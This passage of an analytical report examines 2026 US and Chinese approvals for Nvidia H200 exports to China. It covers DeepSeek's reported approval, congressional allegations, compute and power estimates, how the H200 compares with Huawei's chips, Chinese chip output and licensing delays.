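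The evidence for DeepSeek's approval is thinner than for those of the three internet companies. Four people described those approvals to Reuters, and Bloomberg separately named all three companies. DeepSeek's approval was reported in one story with two sources, and TrendForce's *DeepSeek Moves Closer to NVIDIA H200 Chips* and Domino Theory repeated it without adding sources of their own. But the two people knew about the approvals for all four companies, so they probably had some link to the regulators and not only to DeepSeek.

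### Permission to buy or permission to import

On 3 February Trivium China questioned whether this was an import approval. Its *Did Beijing just approve H200 imports for DeepSeek?* (2026) quotes Reuters as writing that DeepSeek had approval "to buy" the chips.

The rest of the Reuters story supports the doubt. Reuters wrote that Chinese authorities had the final say on whether the chip could be shipped in, but did not report that they had decided. The safest reading is that two ministries no longer objected to DeepSeek placing an order, and that DeepSeek still faced the same further steps as the other three companies.

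### How DeepSeek differs from the internet companies

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, develops large AI models and publishes their weights, so anyone can download and run them. It became famous in early 2025, when its V3 and R1 models rivalled some of the best American ones despite using far less computing power. DeepSeek needs chips mainly to train and run its models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent develop models too, but they also buy chips for their large businesses in advertising, shopping, games or cloud computing.

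A fairly small number of H200s could make a big difference to DeepSeek. The company reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. The H800 matches the H200's arithmetic speed in AI calculations, but it has less memory and exchanges data with other chips more slowly. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H200s could repeat the run in under 12 days. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments.

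DeepSeek also differs in that American lawmakers dispute where it got the chips it already has. The House Select Committee on China concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek runs on advanced Nvidia chips that the United States restricts from export to China. This does not by itself show a violation, because the description fits the H800, which Nvidia sold legally in China until the American rules of October 2023. A company that bought H800s before then could keep using them. It is less clear whether DeepSeek also has chips that it could never have bought legally.

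### What Moolenaar alleged

The best-known American complaint about DeepSeek and Nvidia came two days before Reuters reported the approval. On 28 January, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about how to enforce the new H200 export rule. The letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) draws on documents that Nvidia had given the committee. The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

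Moolenaar alleged that Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek "extensive technical support" that helped it get near-frontier performance from the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American controls. In records he quoted, Nvidia attributed the efficiency gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and reported that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Nvidia staff had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for business customers.

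The letter also cites an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, which used procurement records to show that China's armed forces were adopting DeepSeek's models. Military hospitals and planning units for defence mobilisation had reportedly begun using them. Procurement documents and state media also pointed to tests of DeepSeek-based tools for command and intelligence work.

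Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist at the time, that there was no public sign it was a military contractor, and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial customer. He did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping the army. He argued that Nvidia could not have known about DeepSeek's military ties and will not know about those of its H200 customers either. He wrote that sales to supposedly civilian buyers "will inevitably result in a violation of the military end use restrictions". He wanted the department to enforce the rule strictly, even if that ended all H200 exports to China.

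He asked for a briefing by 13 February and for guidance on how the department would stop the military from getting the kind of access it had gained through DeepSeek. He also asked for restrictions on Chinese AI models in the United States, citing a test in which the security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

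### How strong the evidence is

The quotations are weaker evidence of Nvidia's role than they look. Both phrases appear word for word in the technical report that DeepSeek published with V3 in December 2024, where they describe DeepSeek's own work. Nvidia's staff may have copied them into an internal summary. The letter does not describe anything specific that Nvidia's engineers built, fixed or advised on, though the records may contain better evidence. Nvidia quite likely gave some support, since chipmakers routinely help important customers tune their software, but it is much less clear whether that support was decisive.

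The letter also blurs the distinction between R1 and V3. It says the records show how Nvidia's support helped DeepSeek improve R1, but the training figure is for V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) repeats the letter's link between the co-design and R1.

The evidence that the military uses DeepSeek's models is stronger, because it comes from procurement records. But the "access" Moolenaar wanted to prevent was to published weights, which the H200 rule does little to restrict. If publishing a model that soldiers can download counts as military use of the chips that trained it, DeepSeek and almost every other Chinese developer of open models would be ineligible for H200s.

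Refusing DeepSeek the H200 would not make the models it has already released unavailable. It might slow the next ones, though V3 is some evidence against this, since DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export controls. Supporters of stricter controls can reply that this only shows the earlier limits were too loose.

Nvidia answered that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". The letter, however, was mostly about who uses the models, not the chips. Nvidia's statement to Reuters did not deny that its engineers had helped DeepSeek. The Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposes stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology.

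### Blacklisting, licences and deliveries

In the spring, DeepSeek came close to losing any chance of an American licence. Stan (2026) reported on 17 June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's main trade blacklist. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing would probably have ended case-by-case review for DeepSeek, because Nvidia has to certify that no company on the relevant blacklists is a party to the sale.

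There is no sign in press accounts that DeepSeek got a licence, though they leave room for one. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The records run from December 2025 to May 2026. A Reuters story on the release, AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), names four of the buyers:

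| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Others, not named in the story | about 607,000 |

The committee drew attention to the four companies because they are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, so DeepSeek's absence from the group means little. ByteDance is not among the four either, although the United States had been ready to license sales to it since January. A New York Times investigation published on 7 November reported that roughly two dozen Chinese companies had been cleared to buy or handle H200s. The summary in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) names several, including Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business, but not DeepSeek.

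Even with a licence, DeepSeek would not have received many chips by the summer. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The next day, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers were getting licences but deliveries remained negligible.

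The first deliveries to named companies came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) lists ByteDance and Tencent as recipients, but not DeepSeek. Nvidia has since stopped shipping. DeepSeek could in principle rent H200s from a cloud company that has some, but Nvidia would have had to disclose DeepSeek to BIS as an intended remote user.

### The chips behind V4 and V5

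When the approval came, DeepSeek was about to release its next model, V4. The Information expected the release in mid-February, only two weeks later, so H200s that DeepSeek had not yet ordered could hardly have helped to train V4. Whenever V4 launched, DeepSeek did not train it on H200s imported under the January approval. Reuters reported in May that none of the licensed H200s had reached China, and by early June other engineers were already working on the finished model.

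Those engineers belonged to a team led by Huawei. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites the government of Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, in reporting that they used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Post-training adjusts a model that has already been pre-trained on a huge body of text, for example to make it better at following instructions or solving problems, and usually takes far less computing than pre-training. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, not just a small added set, which is a respectable test of the chips. But it does not show that Huawei's chips could have trained V4 from scratch, or that DeepSeek had used them to do so. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chips had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training.

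DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

In November the Chinese financial outlet STAR Market Daily, citing industry sources, reported that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950 and writes that the plan could extend DeepSeek's work with Huawei from inference to full training in 2027. If full training on Huawei's chips is still to come, DeepSeek probably pre-trained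 V4 mostly on Nvidia's. This doesn't establish which Nvidia chips it used, or whether the old H800s were enough for a model with more than twice as many parameters as V3.

DeepSeek has already done much of the software work needed to move to Huawei chips. On 30 September it released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. They include code for multiplying matrices, for the "attention" step in which a model relates each word to the others, and for passing data between chips. DeepSeek is also helping Huawei shape its future AI chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips in a Growing Challenge*.

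Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the relationship between the two companies as an exchange: Huawei lacks a leading AI developer to prove its chips, and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, possibly by 2027. That forecast depends on Huawei delivering enough training chips on time. If it does, H200s will become less useful to DeepSeek each year, because using them would mean maintaining its code for two kinds of chip. If Huawei is late, DeepSeek will still need Nvidia's chips for its largest training runs. There is no evidence yet that DeepSeek has received any under the January approval.

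## What 400,000 H200s would add to China's computing power

The 400,000 H200s that Beijing reportedly approved in January 2026 could have trained one of that year's largest AI models in about three months. Few reached the mainland, so this is only what China could have gained.

### A three-month training run

An H200 can do 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The 16-bit speed is the safer basis for an estimate, because 8-bit training was still in early adoption in 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. At 16 bits, 400,000 chips have a combined peak speed of about 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

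Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other, so developers get only part of the peak speed. If they get 40 per cent of it, the 400,000 chips would do 1.6 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. Over a 90-day run, or 7.8 million seconds, that would total 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

The 40 per cent is an assumption, and a rough check against DeepSeek's V3 suggests it is slightly optimistic for 16-bit arithmetic and very optimistic for 8-bit. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the reported 2.788 million GPU hours gives 327 trillion operations a second per chip. That is a third of the H800's 16-bit peak, or a sixth of its 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at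 8 bits. The H800's slow links between chips probably lowered the figure, but a run on 400,000 chips would involve far more communication than DeepSeek's run on 2,048.

| Share of peak speed achieved | Operations in 90 days at 16 bits | Operations in 90 days at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 30 per cent | 0.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 40 per cent | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
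| 50 per cent | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The total also rises in proportion to the length of the run, which could last longer than three months. The research group Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. The 400,000 H200s could do about two and a half times as much in 90 days. But the largest runs have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so Grok 4, from 2025, is an outdated comparison. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a leading model of 2026, "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5". If this outsider's guess is about right, the H200s would need 95 days to match that run. The post also forecasts a run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations by 2028, which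 would take these chips four years.

Beijing had approved the 400,000 chips for three competing companies, so nobody would have used all of them to train one model. An equal third would perform 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, slightly fewer than were used to train Grok 4. If a company bought only the 75,000 chips reportedly allowed under its American licence, they would perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in the same period.

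Even those totals assume that a company uses its H200s for nothing else. It would also want them to serve users and run experiments, which published estimates of training leave out. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* counts only the final training run, although OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

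### The electricity they would draw

Nvidia lists the H200's maximum power as 700 watts, so 400,000 chips would draw up to 280 megawatts. A complete server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to the Institute for Progress, so the total including servers would be up to 510 megawatts.

Cooling and other losses would add to the power needed. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) uses an all-in figure of 2.17 kilowatts per chip for the newer B200, about 21 per cent above the chip's share of its server's maximum power. With the same margin, the H200s would need about 620 megawatts. Running at full power, they would consume 1.3 terawatt-hours in 90 days and 5.4 in a year. The annual figure is about 0.05 per cent of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours that China uses each year. National power supply would not be an obstacle, but the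 buyers would still have to find data centres with several hundred megawatts to spare.

Getting the same computing power from Huawei's chips would take considerably more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that probably uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. The site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of electricity for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processor, but its share of a server's power is only 1.3 kilowatts. Matching 400,000 H200s would take about five data centres like Horinger and 840 megawatts before cooling, compared with 510 megawatts for the H200s. The real gap may be a little smaller, since Horinger's figure probably includes networking equipment that the H200 servers would also need.

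Those five data centres would still be small by American standards. Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Together, the 400,000 H200s would provide about a third of Colossus 2's capacity.

### One H200 against an H20 and Huawei's chips

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has been on sale since early 2026, and the 950DT is due in volume in the fourth quarter. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) gave specifications for both versions and said that a system of 384 910Cs delivers 300,000 TFLOPS, or 781 per chip. Most of the memory figures come from Epoch AI.

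| | H20 | H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | 148 | 989 | 781 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Speed at 8 bits (TFLOPS) | 296 | 1,979 | No native support | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Speed at 4 bits (TFLOPS) | No native support | No native support | No native support | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 128 | 128 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

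The speeds are for floating-point numbers, which developers normally use in training. The 910C is already more than five times as fast as the H20 at 16 bits, although its memory is slower.

Published estimates of the H200's lead over Huawei's chips vary mainly because they use different number formats. The Institute for Progress estimates that the H200 is only 32 per cent faster than the 910C, while the fund manager Nori Chiou told Reuters that it was two to three times as fast as the best Chinese chips. Both can be right, because the H200 is about 1.3 times as fast as a 910C for training at 16 bits and 2.5 times as fast for training at 8 bits, which the 910C would have to do at 16 bits. The H200 is about twice as fast as an Ascend 950 at 8 bits, but has no advantage in calculations that the 950 can do at 4 bits.

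Huawei made the 950 smaller than the 910C, cutting each of its two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. Epoch AI thinks it did so for manufacturing reasons. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but the 950 depends on China's SMIC, whose process produces more defects, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI rates a 910C at 0.79 of an H100 and a 950 at about 0.5. The 950 is faster than the 910C only for developers who can use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

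The 950PR's weakness is its memory bandwidth, which is a third of the H200's. Huawei designed the chip for "prefill", the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. Arithmetic speed matters more than bandwidth in prefill, as it does in training. When generating an answer with a 70-gigabyte model, a single 950PR could produce at most 23 tokens a second for one user, compared with 69 for an H200. The 950DT's maximum would be 57, the same as an H20's.

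The 950PR card that Huawei put on sale is also slower than the company promised in its roadmap. TrendForce cites a report that the card has 112 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second and a power draw of 600 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives the card's 4-bit speed as 1,560 TFLOPS, which Huawei says is 2.87 times the H20's. That ratio is not very meaningful because the H20 cannot calculate natively at 4 bits.

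### What the software adds or takes away

Huawei's CANN platform has improved faster for inference than for training. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, only CANN and Nvidia's CUDA ran it well from the first day, according to Shan and colleagues. Only CUDA had done so for V3 and R1. The 950 also has hardware support for the way CUDA programs organise their work, which should make CUDA code easier to move to it.

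Chinese chips have a worse record in training. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek tried to train a model, R2, on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, but predicts that developers will train on the chips at extra cost when they can't get Western ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

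Software can change a chip's useful speed by more than the differences in the table. Shan and colleagues measured V4 on AMD's MI355X chip as engineers rewrote the code, and throughput rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days. This is an extreme case, because the chip started at an almost unusable one or two tokens a second per user. On the B200, where the software worked well from the beginning, throughput at a comfortable reading speed still rose by about 1.7 times in six weeks. They also had Huawei results, but as of June they had not published their direct comparison with the H200.

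### Why chip-to-chip figures mislead in large clusters

In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of a calculation and then exchange results before starting the next step. Suppose they spend 70 per cent of the time calculating and 30 per cent exchanging data. Replacing them with chips that calculate twice as fast, on the same network, would cut calculation to 35 per cent of the original time, but exchanging data would still take 30 per cent. The whole run would take 65 per cent of the original time, making it about 1.5 times as fast.

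Networking is Huawei's strongest area. Nvidia normally sells the H200 in groups of eight, and each chip can send 450 gigabytes a second to the others in its group. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips at about 400 gigabytes a second per chip. Some models divide their work among many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Spreading the experts over a larger group of chips means each chip holds fewer of them, so for these models the 910C may come closer to the H200 than its specifications suggest.

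Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 950DTs and performs 8-bit arithmetic about as fast as 4,000 H200s. However, Epoch AI points out that Huawei cannot connect so many chips to one another at full speed. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but distant ones share connections that may be congested. Huawei does not publish the measurements needed to tell how much this slows a real workload.

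Comparisons of whole systems can also mislead. Xu said the SuperPoD would deliver 6.7 times as much computing power as a rival Nvidia system, with 56.8 times as many processors. By those numbers, each Nvidia processor is about 8.5 times as fast as each one in the SuperPoD. Nvidia's marketing can be just as misleading. The company claims its Blackwell systems have 30 times the H200's inference performance, but the Institute for Progress estimates about 1.7 times after adjusting for number formats, networking and price. For training, the institute estimates that a cluster of H200s costs about 50 per cent more than an equally fast cluster of B300s, the best Blackwell chips.

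### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, half of them 950PRs. The 2026 total would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce.

Other estimates differ widely:

| Source | Estimate for Huawei |
|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, June 2025 | No more than 200,000 chips in 2025 |
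| Bloomberg's sources on Huawei's plans, 2025 | 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend chips |
| Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) | 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, on deliberately high assumptions |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026 |

Part of the disagreement arises because some of Bloomberg's figures, which appear in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, are in dies rather than chips. Both the 910C and the 950 have two processor dies, so 1.6 million dies make 800,000 chips. Bloomberg's sources also spoke before the 950PR went on sale, and they may not have expected Huawei to make so many chips with slower memory.

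Kessler was describing Huawei's production capacity and may have left out chips it assembled from foreign parts. He was also defending export controls to Congress, so a low number suited his case. Huawei has the opposite incentive, because customers who doubt it can deliver will try to buy elsewhere. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* described its estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 as double the highest public estimates at the time. Epoch AI has since arrived at the same number, so the early estimates were probably much too low.

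Huawei's rival Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, and Alibaba and Baidu design their own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese AI chip output, measured by computing power. On that basis, all Chinese companies would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

### What limits production

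The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. South Korean companies dominate the market. Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung, before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, according to SemiAnalysis research reported by The Decoder. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

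China's leading memory maker, CXMT, can so far replace only a small part of the foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 Ascend chips. Epoch AI thinks that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 would have Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 would depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the other 750,000, all 950PRs, would not use HBM. That explains why Huawei made the 950PR its biggest seller, even though it has a third of the H200's bandwidth.

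Processor manufacturing is now a less immediate limit on Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend dies would require at most 20,000 wafers a month. Smaller companies such as Cambricon may still struggle to get capacity, since they compete for it with Huawei and makers of smartphone processors.

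SMIC's technology limits how fast each chip it makes can be. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. The first chip on Huawei's roadmap to match the H200's 8-bit speed is the Ascend 960, due in the fourth quarter of 2027.

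### How much demand goes unmet

Orders for H200s are the best substitute for a direct measure of unmet demand, which nobody publishes. Reuters reported orders for more than two million chips, according to The Standard, while the Financial Times reported just over half that number. The higher figure is nearly twice what all Chinese chipmakers would produce in 2026, and the lower figure is roughly equal to their output.

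Both figures may overstate firm demand, and renting chips abroad would meet some of it. But the figures would have to be greatly exaggerated for there to be no gap. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Shi Shenchang, an export control lawyer in Shanghai, thinks Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap in the near term.

### The H200s as a share of a year's supply

The 400,000 H200s would count as 400,000 H100-equivalents. How large an addition that is depends on the estimate of Huawei's output. The table assumes that Huawei makes 80 per cent of the Chinese total, that the 200,000 chips other than 910Cs in Bloomberg's figures are 950s, and that CFR's 2 million chips have the same average speed as Epoch AI's 1.5 million.

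| Estimate for 2026 | Output of all Chinese chipmakers (H100-equivalents) | H200s compared with that output | H200s as a share of the combined supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's sources | 720,000 | 56 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Epoch AI | 1,100,000 | 36 per cent | 27 per cent |
| CFR, high assumptions | 1,470,000 | 27 per cent | 21 per cent |

The H200s look slightly more valuable when measured by memory bandwidth. They would have about half as much bandwidth as all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, compared with 45 per cent as much computing speed.

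The combined supply leaves out smuggled Nvidia chips and other imports, and counting them would lower the H200s' share. Cambricon's output could lower it too. If Cambricon meets its target and its chips are as fast as the Ascend 950, it would produce about 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 220,000 that Epoch AI's figures leave for all of Huawei's Chinese competitors. Weak software for Chinese chips would raise the H200s' share, because those chips would then deliver less of their listed speed. The 400,000 H200s would plausibly have made up between a fifth and a little over a third of China's new AI computing power in 2026.

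## Why no approved chips had arrived by the summer of 2026

Nvidia had planned to deliver its first H200s to China from stock before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February 2026. By mid-July it had shipped only a handful. Until about March, the United States delayed the chips at least as much as China did, because it had not settled its licence terms. After that, Nvidia had licences for several large buyers, and the main obstacle was that Beijing would not let those buyers go ahead.

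### The review in Washington

The January rule made licences possible, but BIS still had to decide on each application together with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Under the usual procedure, those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, an interagency committee chaired by a Commerce Department official decides, and a department that objects can appeal to a higher committee and eventually to the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, though BIS can pause the count in some cases.

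On 19 December 2025, while the presumption of denial was still in force, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports this from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. On the usual timetable, Nvidia should have had an answer by about 19 March.

According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported on 3 February that the Commerce Department had finished its analysis but the State Department wanted tougher restrictions on how China could use the chips. The two departments had apparently settled their differences by 10 February, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing that they had worked out "very detailed" licence terms together, which Nvidia "must live with" (Alper and Lawder, 2026, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*). Asked whether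 he trusted China to respect the limits on the chips' use, Lutnick deferred to Trump.

### The dispute over checks on buyers

Nvidia had not accepted those terms. The ByteDance licence had already been held up because Nvidia refused some conditions, including the customer checks as drafted. *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026) cited three people who said Nvidia was also negotiating over licences for other Chinese companies.

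Nvidia replied that it was only an intermediary between the US government and its customers: "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own." It said that customer checks were "not the issue", but that the conditions had to be "commercially practical" or buyers would turn to foreign alternatives.

Nvidia had a point about needing its customers' agreement, because only ByteDance can say who rents computing time on ByteDance's chips. But "intermediary" understates Nvidia's role, because Nvidia applies for the licence and has to certify that the buyer meets the conditions. Nvidia also did not say in its statement which condition it considered impractical, so it is hard to tell whether it was resisting a demand that no customer could meet or bargaining for an easier one.

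BIS had a practical reason to leave much of the checking to Nvidia and its customers. Kessler told Congress in written testimony the following July (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026) that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Its enforcement unit had 299 positions and only 25 officials stationed abroad, who had to cover every controlled product. Kessler asked for 669 positions, 65 of them overseas. Even that many would be too few to inspect Chinese data centres regularly, and Beijing might not allow inspections.

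On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Sun Daily's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* (2026) quotes him as saying of H200 sales to China, "My understanding is that so far none have been sold."

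Nvidia must have accepted some version of the American terms within the next three weeks. At its GTC conference in mid-March, it said it had export licences and orders for several Chinese customers (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*, 2026). It is unclear whether Nvidia gave way or the US government softened its conditions.

### Huang and Lutnick disagree about Beijing

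On 17 March, Huang told reporters that Nvidia had the necessary approvals from both governments and was restarting production for the Chinese market. But on 22 April, Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. He said the Chinese central government wanted companies to keep investing in domestic industry and so had "not let them, as of yet, buy the chips," according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*.

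Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 5 May about the apparent contradiction. He asked how many H200s the department had licensed, how many more it planned to license and how many had reached China (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026).

Huang's report of orders and Lutnick's report of no sales can both be true, since a company can order chips months before it receives them. Their accounts of Chinese permission are harder to reconcile. Huang may have been counting January's conditional approvals, which Lutnick evidently did not regard as permission to buy. Reuters' source at a Chinese company supports Lutnick's account, since the source was still unsure of Beijing's final approval in March.

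Nvidia's decision to restart production suggests that Huang was at least sincere, because the company was committing money and factory capacity to older chips, many of which would be hard to sell elsewhere if Beijing blocked the imports. A production shortage cannot explain the lack of deliveries, because Nvidia already had far more chips in stock than it needed for a first batch.

Lutnick's department issues the licences, so he was well placed to know whether licensed chips had left the United States. He was a weaker source on Beijing's thinking. At the April hearing he said that Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led on trade with China, while "I focus on the rest of the world". He was also fairly tentative about whether Chinese companies wanted the chips, telling Coons, "My understanding is their cloud companies want to buy these chips," according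 to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*.

Lutnick had some reason to emphasise Beijing's part in the delay. Senators were attacking the policy of selling the chips, and Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, said she had intelligence that the United States was exporting top-quality chips to China. Lutnick could answer that China had not bought any. Reuters' sources blamed disagreements in both countries over the terms of sale, so the American conditions were probably still causing some of the delay in April.

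### About ten licensed buyers

By mid-May, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The companies included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, Reuters reported. Lenovo and Foxconn had licences to act as distributors, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Customers could buy up to 75,000 chips each, either directly from Nvidia or through an authorised intermediary, TrendForce reported.

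The records released in November largely support this. A BIS summary dated 11 May lists 21 approved applications for a total of 879,868 chips. Ten buyers with 75,000 chips each would account for 750,000. The records also include AMD's MI325X, which may explain much of the difference. BIS had marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", according to J News Network.

The US government had a financial interest in the delivery of the approved chips. If all of them had been H200s at about $27,000 each, they would have cost $23.8 billion, and the government could have collected up to $5.9 billion from its 25 per cent tariff.

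BIS had still approved only about a quarter of what companies had asked for:

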